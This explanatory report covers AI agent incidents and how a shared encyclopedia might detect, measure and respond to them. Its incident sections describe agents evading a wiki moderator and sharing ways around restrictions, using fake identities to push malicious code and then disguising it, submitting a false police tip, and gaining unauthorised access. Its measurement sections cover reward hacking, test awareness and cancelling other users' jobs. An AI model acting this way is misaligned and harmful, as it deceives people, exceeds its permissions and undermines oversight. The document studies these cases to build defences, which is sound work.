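AI agents began using DseWiki as a message board in May 2026. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research tasks and left one another answers and links, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They also shared advice on getting around restrictions. This timeline combines SiliconANGLE's account with programmer Simon Willison's in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

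| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edits |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts deleting pages |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 21 June | Someone browses the wiki from OpenAI's own network |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish their findings |
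| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The researchers counted nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki. About three-quarters of them came in a single week that began two weeks after the moderator had noticed the activity, so detection wasn't the main failure. The moderator kept deleting pages, but the agents made backup copies and continued.

Limits on individual accounts would have done little, because the agents posted under more than 3,700 names and averaged fewer than five edits per name. Even in the busiest week, the agents together averaged only about 1.3 edits a minute, a slower rate than Wikipedia's bot policy allows for a single bot. A limit on the whole site would have worked much better. On a wiki that gets two honest edits a year, a moderator could approve every edit by hand with almost no inconvenience, provided the old software allowed it. A busy encyclopedia can't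 review every page this way, but it can temporarily review edits to the pages under attack.

### Working out whose agents they were

The edits themselves are well established because the wiki's history recorded them. The researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, used that history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted.

Linking the edits to OpenAI took more inference. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half the accounts had names referring to the company. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. TechSpot reports that the researchers also found requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, but that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution.

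None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and Azure has many other customers. The visits from OpenAI's network are harder to explain away, especially since the edits stopped the next day. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own by acknowledging what it called the "wiki incident". If OpenAI had signed the agents' requests in the way described earlier, a valid signature could have identified their operator in May.

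It is less clear what OpenAI knew at the time. The researchers infer from the visits that employees discovered the activity in June and stopped it. Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that company officials had known for weeks before the story came out and had kept quiet. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that the company denied its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI disputed calling the activity hacking. Sydney Von Arx, who leads Nightingale, told TechSpot it was extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted its agents to do this.

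The evidence about who ran the agents is weaker for the sites found later. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers had identified at least 12 more sites by 9 September. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to that report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. They could read the posts but usually couldn't tell who was running the agents, and others had not confirmed many of the finds.

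One of those volunteers, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent search the web for the swarm's odd account names and repeated phrases. Within hours of the first report, he was sharing sites it hadn't mentioned. Publishing detailed evidence from one breach thus helped people find others quickly. But searching by style can also lead to mistakes, since different agents may use similar phrases. A match should therefore be investigated further before anyone penalises a named company.

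### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

News of these incidents led the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, to search its own records. On 5 October it reported several kinds of activity by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) gives the details:

- **Edits.** Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, where general readers wouldn't see them. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks the agents may have intended to misuse it. Nobody had sought approval for any of the edits.
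- **A note-taking tool.** Some agents tried to compromise a public tool that the foundation hosts, but failed. Others used it to keep notes about their tasks.
- **Traffic.** Agents made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia.

The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had coordinated through its sites. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment. The attribution therefore remains the foundation's own conclusion, whereas OpenAI has acknowledged the DseWiki case.

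The traffic may have done more damage than the edits. The foundation thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data that was more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation's caution is appropriate, because the timing alone doesn't show how much of the overload the traffic caused. Staff noticed the outage in May, but the foundation didn't publicly connect it with OpenAI's agents until almost five months later.

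Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, stressed how much effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity. Volunteers and security staff have to find and undo such edits, and heavy automated traffic can shut out human visitors. In a statement quoted in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), she said the foundation is already paying for the increase in traffic. In 2025, the foundation reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, though that figure covers bots from every operator.

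Operators also pay to investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, which OpenAI said cost more than $500,000 a day. But OpenAI can search its records for all the sites its agents visited, while each site's owner can see only that site's traffic. A teacher who runs a chemistry wiki can't reasonably be expected to investigate a swarm of agents. It would be fairer and more efficient for the operator to search its records and tell the site owners what it finds.

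### Fake support for a code change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found attribution easier because it was running the agents itself. It tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and in July it gave seven models a security challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to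 make it look harmless. It kept working on the project for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public, who was also suspicious of the code, opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

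This was a small Sybil attack. It might have succeeded if the project had counted expressions of support, but it failed because the maintainer judged the code itself. The encyclopedia's reviewers can make a similar check by opening the cited source.

General security monitoring alerted AISI's security team on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs and published its findings on 4 August. Live monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner, but AISI had none.

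The 10 runs don't give a reliable rate of misconduct. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and agents in later runs found and used them, so the runs weren't independent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted similarly when they had everything they needed.

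Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports.

At first, AISI couldn't tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, replayed the situation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Asking an agent for its view of a rule is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were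 being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

### When only the operator can tell

Many sites receive only a completed form, without a wiki's record of who edited what. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, on a real website that Anthropic didn't name. Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, and The Business Times, in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, covered a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

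The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of all the cases in its report as minimal. The police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The criticism is fair even though this tip did little harm, because a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police had little chance of discovering on their own that an AI agent had written this one.

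Anthropic said it withheld the names of affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. This compromise is reasonable if the affected parties learn everything they need, but it makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

Operators can also miss breaches in their own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth, from January, was discovered only in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.

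Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. As with the encyclopedia's two-stage check, the second stage could not catch anything the first had missed. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, which may share some of its blind spots. Anthropic has arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review the incidents independently.

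### Getting operators to disclose

OpenAI said it had stayed silent about DseWiki because it regarded the wiki activity as "misalignment", meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions, and it had usually reported misalignment in research publications. By contrast, it had treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the day after the company's normal response began. In a statement covered by Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI said its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard.

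The distinction makes some sense in a research laboratory, but it is no use to the moderator who has to delete the pages. The encyclopedia should therefore define reportable incidents by their effect on the site, whatever the operator thinks caused them.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides how to apply it.

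The law did not clearly require disclosure. Nolan reports that no American legislation covered the incident, while the European Union's AI Act may have. Providers of the most capable models have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. But Constantin notes that the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed don't cover this kind of event (*OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

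Outside reviews can help, but reviewers depend on the operator for access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in three outside researchers and set the terms of their review. They had only a few days on site, and the review covered roughly one week. Critics told Nolan that this arrangement ruled out a genuinely independent investigation, partly because outside reviewers need to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access. Users of a shared information system would be better served by reviewers the operator can't choose or exclude.

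Disclosure makes honest operators look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may mostly reflect how much each company publishes. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

The encyclopedia can encourage operators to report their agents' violations by charging less for the ones they report. The earlier two-stage check catches 81% of violations and takes 12.4 from the deposit for each, so a hidden violation costs an operator about 10 on average. An operator that discovers its agent's mistake will save money by reporting it if the charge is below 10. The lower charge should apply only to prompt reports, because otherwise the hotel company could keep a misleading paragraph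 up all summer and still pay less by reporting it afterward.

### Steps in a response

Suppose a resort's agent has spent a week deleting mentions of polluted beaches from an encyclopedia, making 400 edits from 40 accounts. The cases suggest the following steps for the encyclopedia.

1. **Preserve the record.** Moderators should copy the logs and hide bad pages instead of erasing them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as an agent's inputs, and the agent's own errors in understanding or acting. Testing each explanation takes different evidence. The encyclopedia has the edits, but only the operator has the agent's instructions and reasoning, so moderators should ask the operator to keep those at once.

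2. **Contain the damage.** This shouldn't wait until anyone knows who is responsible. Moderators can block the 40 accounts and require approval for edits to beach articles without knowing which resort is behind them. AISI contained its incident within an hour, whereas on DseWiki the edits continued for 20 days after the moderator noticed them.

3. **Attribute the acts.** Moderators should record how they know who the operator is, and distinguish a confession or a valid signature from a resemblance in style. A resemblance can justify asking a resort for its logs. Keeping its deposit requires stronger evidence, because a competitor could imitate its agent.

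4. **Repair what changed.** At ten minutes each, checking 400 edits one by one would take about 67 hours. Moderators could restore the deleted passages first and then review any that the operator defends. They should also remove accounts and instructions that the agent left behind, as AISI did with help from GitHub, which hosted the software project. Otherwise, another agent could pick them up.

5. **Notify the people affected.** These include the editors whose work the agent deleted and other sites where it may have been active. A public report should contain enough detail for those sites to search their own logs, but should leave out private information and unrepaired weaknesses. It should also label suspicions as suspicions, as the foundation did.

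6. **Change the rule or the system.** After its incident, AISI decided to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed its July incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Retraining a model may reduce that willingness, but the encyclopedia can't retrain the resort's agent. It can require a second editor's approval for any deletion of a safety warning, which would also stop the next agent that tries.

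## Measuring whether cooperation holds

Once the encyclopedia requires a second editor to approve deletions of safety warnings, its administrators will want to know whether the rule works. They can't judge this only from the number of violations that checkers find, because that number falls both when agents behave better and when checkers miss more.

### Five measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | What it should reveal | How it can mislead |
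|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 edits | How common bad conduct is | An agent can dilute its record with trivial edits |
| Share of violators caught | Whether checks are likely to deter | Nobody knows how many violators escaped notice |
| Share of compliant participants penalised | Whether enforcement is fair | People who leave without appealing don't show up as mistakes |
| Benefit to the group, after the costs of checking and penalties | Whether enforcement is worth having | The total can rise while a free rider takes most of the gain |
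| Share of people who keep contributing | Whether the community will last | New agents can keep the number of edits steady while people leave |

If an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 edits and then makes 4,000 edits that only correct commas, its violation rate falls from 10 to 2 per 1,000 edits, although the articles still contain the same ten bad edits.

Counting violators caught instead of violations caught can make checking look more effective than it is. If checkers catch only one violation in ten, an agent that commits 50 has a 99.5% chance of being caught at least once. The encyclopedia could therefore catch nearly every persistent violator while 90% of their bad edits stay up.

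A raw count of complaints is even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents, about 41% of which involved no real damage. We can't calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many tasks agents completed, and the count will rise if more people use agents or post about them.

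Measured cheating rates also depend on how closely people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of a set of cybersecurity tasks. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis individually audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found that 37.1% of successes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, so closer reading may explain only part of the gap.

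Measuring group benefit can also mislead by hiding who gains. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which one deceptive agent joined three cooperative ones. Letting the agents talk raised the group's total payoff from 10.18 to 11.27, but it also roughly tripled the deceptive agent's advantage over the others. The encyclopedia should therefore record who gains as well as the total gain.

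### When detected violations fall

Suppose checkers confirm 1,620 violations among 100,000 edits in March. In April, the encyclopedia starts taking deposits from operators, and checkers confirm 810 among the same number of edits. The deposits may have halved the violations, or agents may have learned to commit violations that the checkers miss.

Planted violations can distinguish these explanations. Each month, auditors slip 200 edits that they know break a rule into the checkers' queue, without saying which ones. The share that checkers catch is an estimate of the share of real violations they catch, so

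estimated violations = confirmed violations / share of planted violations caught

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed violations | 1,620 | 810 |
| Planted violations caught, out of 200 | 162 (81%) | 108 (54%) |
| Estimated violations | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Estimated violations per 1,000 edits | 20 | 15 |

Violations fell by a quarter but appeared to fall by half because detection also got worse. Allowing for chance, the true number of violations was probably between 1,800 and 2,200 in March and between 1,300 and 1,700 in April.

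The estimate is accurate only if the planted violations resemble the ones agents currently commit. If agents have switched to subtler violations and auditors keep planting crude ones, checkers will seem better than they are. Auditors should copy recent violations that were found by means other than the checkers, such as readers' complaints, because the ones checkers have already caught are the easy ones. Planted edits should never reach the published articles.

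Kouremetis found that telling models not to cheat, and warning them of the consequences, lowered the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure. An auditor who looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

Planting an opportunity to break a rule measures conduct more directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can reliably detect any agent that uses them. The encyclopedia could add a fake button for an agent to approve its own edit. Clicking it would always be a violation, so nobody would have to judge the case. But the count would cover only attempts at self-approval, and an agent that ignores the button may still misquote sources.

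### Introducing a rule in stages

Even a real fall in violations may have nothing to do with the new rule. The hotel company may have finished its summer campaign, or operators may have switched to a better model.

Administrators often introduce rules after an unusually bad month, when the next month would usually be better anyway. This effect can be large. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reran simulated group orders and bookings in which Claude Opus 5 agents had failed to honour one person's request, and 45.5% succeeded with no changes. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout raised that only to 47.4%. Without the plain rerun for comparison, this measure would have looked like a success even though it had almost no effect.

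The encyclopedia can make a similar comparison by introducing deposits in half of its subject groups, chosen at random, and in the other half two months later. Suppose the figures in the table come from the first half, and the estimated rate in the waiting half also fell, from 20 per 1,000 to 18. Deposits then account for about 3 of the 5 per 1,000 by which the rate fell in the first half. If deposits work, the rate in the waiting half should fall by about another 3 per 1,000 after they are introduced there.

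Auditors need to plant violations in both halves because deposits may give agents a reason to hide violations, which would lower detection only where the deposits apply. A verifier that gets worse everywhere would affect both halves equally. The halves can also influence each other. If the hotel company's agent moves its flattering paragraphs from travel articles to history articles, the waiting half gets worse and the deposits look more effective than they are.

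The same trial can show whether enforcement saves more time than it loses. A fall of 3 per 1,000 prevents 300 violations a month. If each would have taken up two hours of volunteers' time, that saves 600 hours. Administering the deposits takes 150 hours and appeals take 80, which leaves 370. If mistaken penalties drive away 20 people who each contributed ten hours a month, the net benefit falls to 170 hours. If 40 leave, the encyclopedia has a net loss of 30 hours a month.

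The trial should run for several months because the benefits of punishment may take time to outweigh the losses it causes, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

### Test scores and real conduct

Before an agent has made any edits, test scores can help administrators decide how closely to watch it. The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

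A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps could be. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a margin of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates are also specific to the tasks tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. Neither set of tests measures how other participants would respond to the cheating.

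Tests can also underestimate how often an agent breaks rules, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks it believes are tests, and it recognises 60% of tests. Its measured rate will be 4.6%, less than half its real rate.

Researchers look for test awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety group, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be less visible. The number of remarks is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the number of detected violations. AISI had a similar doubt about the newer Claude models when it replayed its July incident.

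OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A simpler option for the encyclopedia is to choose which edits to check carefully only after agents have made them, so that agents can't behave better on the sampled edits. An agent that suspects any edit could be checked may follow the rules every time, which is what the monitoring is meant to achieve.

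Verifiers need the same precaution. A language model that recognises a planted violation may read it more carefully than it reads real edits. Auditors can test for this by comparing how often the model catches planted violations with how often it had caught violations that readers later reported.

### How violations spread between agents

All these measures treat violations as separate events, but one agent's violation can lead others to commit more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, often with a label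 showing whether the system had accepted it.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
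| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Although the AI reviewer was excellent by the usual measures, approving only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied the approach. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to pass the faulty test.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed, with 39% cheating compared with 32%.

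Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents weren't randomly assigned to have cheating neighbours, so the experiments with planted records are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the spread wasn't permanent.

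Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models rank may depend on the task.

Copying makes early detection more valuable. If each visible violation leads to an average of *R* more, and *R* is below 1, a single violation eventually becomes

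1 / (1 − *R*)

violations in total. That is two if *R* is 0.5, and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, violations keep multiplying until few agents are left to copy them. A checker who removes the first one before other agents see it prevents all the copies too, which a count of individual catches leaves out.

The encyclopedia could measure *R* by immediately hiding half of its confirmed violations, chosen at random, and leaving the others in the page history marked as rejected. Auditors would then compare the later conduct of agents that opened each kind of page. Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread. If removal does stop it, the public notice of a violation should describe the correction but omit any method that agents can copy, and auditors should still have access to the full text.

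Planted violations should look like agents' own work. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats the experimenters had written in only 11.

### Warnings on a shared channel

The channel that spreads a violation can also carry warnings. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% instead of 30% when honest agents posted messages naming the faulty test and the rule. Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

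Vaid relates this to a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues of cheating and whistleblowing in swarms of research agents. Some agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. When someone gives a credible warning about an edit, the encyclopedia should hold the edit until someone reviews it. Otherwise, a participant who notices a violation can't stop others from copying it. False warnings would cause delays, so the reputation scores for reporters should apply here too.

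These experiments included no people. The hypothesis came partly from research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing others do so, so human editors would plausibly copy violations too. But the 94% figure can't be used to estimate how many would, and people may also be quicker than AI agents to recognise cheating and complain.

### Problems that nobody owns

An article can mislead readers even if every edit passes its check. Twenty agents might each accurately update one sentence about a beach, and none mention the sewage spill because it wasn't part of their task.

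*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine at building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, but no program could do both. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. On a second task, recommending news without misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower than its single agents. Testing one agent, or using only one task, therefore predicts poorly how a team will behave.

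Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each participant leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, discover harm, or try to fix it. Accounting for those three behaviours removed 84% of the gap, but this is a statistical association, and the behaviours explained less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with power to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

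The encyclopedia could name an editor responsible for each group of articles, and its auditors should score a sample of whole articles as well as single edits. All the teams ran on Claude models and the safety lead was also an agent, so the study does not show whether a human lead could keep up with eight fast colleagues.

Those teams shared a goal, whereas the encyclopedia's agents serve different operators. Paliskara and colleagues studied that situation in 77 scenarios, comparing groups in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from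 66% to 10%.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher on total group benefit than runs of the same scenario without it, so an administrator who looked only at the total would have missed this misconduct and favoured the agents that ignored other people's wishes.

Some failures had simple remedies. In the group orders and bookings, agents often checked out before reading a message with someone's request. When the failed Opus 5 runs were rerun with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without the block. The encyclopedia could similarly require an agent to open the discussion page before changing a disputed paragraph.

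The users in these scenarios were simulated, so they couldn't lose patience, correct their agents or leave. Language models judged whether agents had consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare those judgements with people's.

### Measuring the effect on people

Administrators have to track the encyclopedia's own editors to learn whether people keep contributing. The staggered trial allows this if they count people and agents separately. They should rely on accounts with personhood credentials where they can, since an undisclosed agent that edits every day would otherwise look like an unusually loyal volunteer.

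A trial needs many people to detect a small drop in how many editors return. Suppose 60% of new editors normally return the following month, and a rule lowers that to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs about 1,500 newcomers under the new rule and 1,500 under the old one. An encyclopedia that gains 300 human editors a month would have to run the trial for ten months. The trial would need to be longer still if editors in the same subject group influence one another, because their decisions to stay or leave wouldn't be independent.

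A small encyclopedia can't wait for that much evidence about every rule. It could instead contact everyone who stops editing after a penalty, and have an auditor recheck those cases first. This would find some of the mistaken penalties that nobody appealed, soon enough to apologise and invite the person back, but it wouldn't measure how many people the rule drives away.
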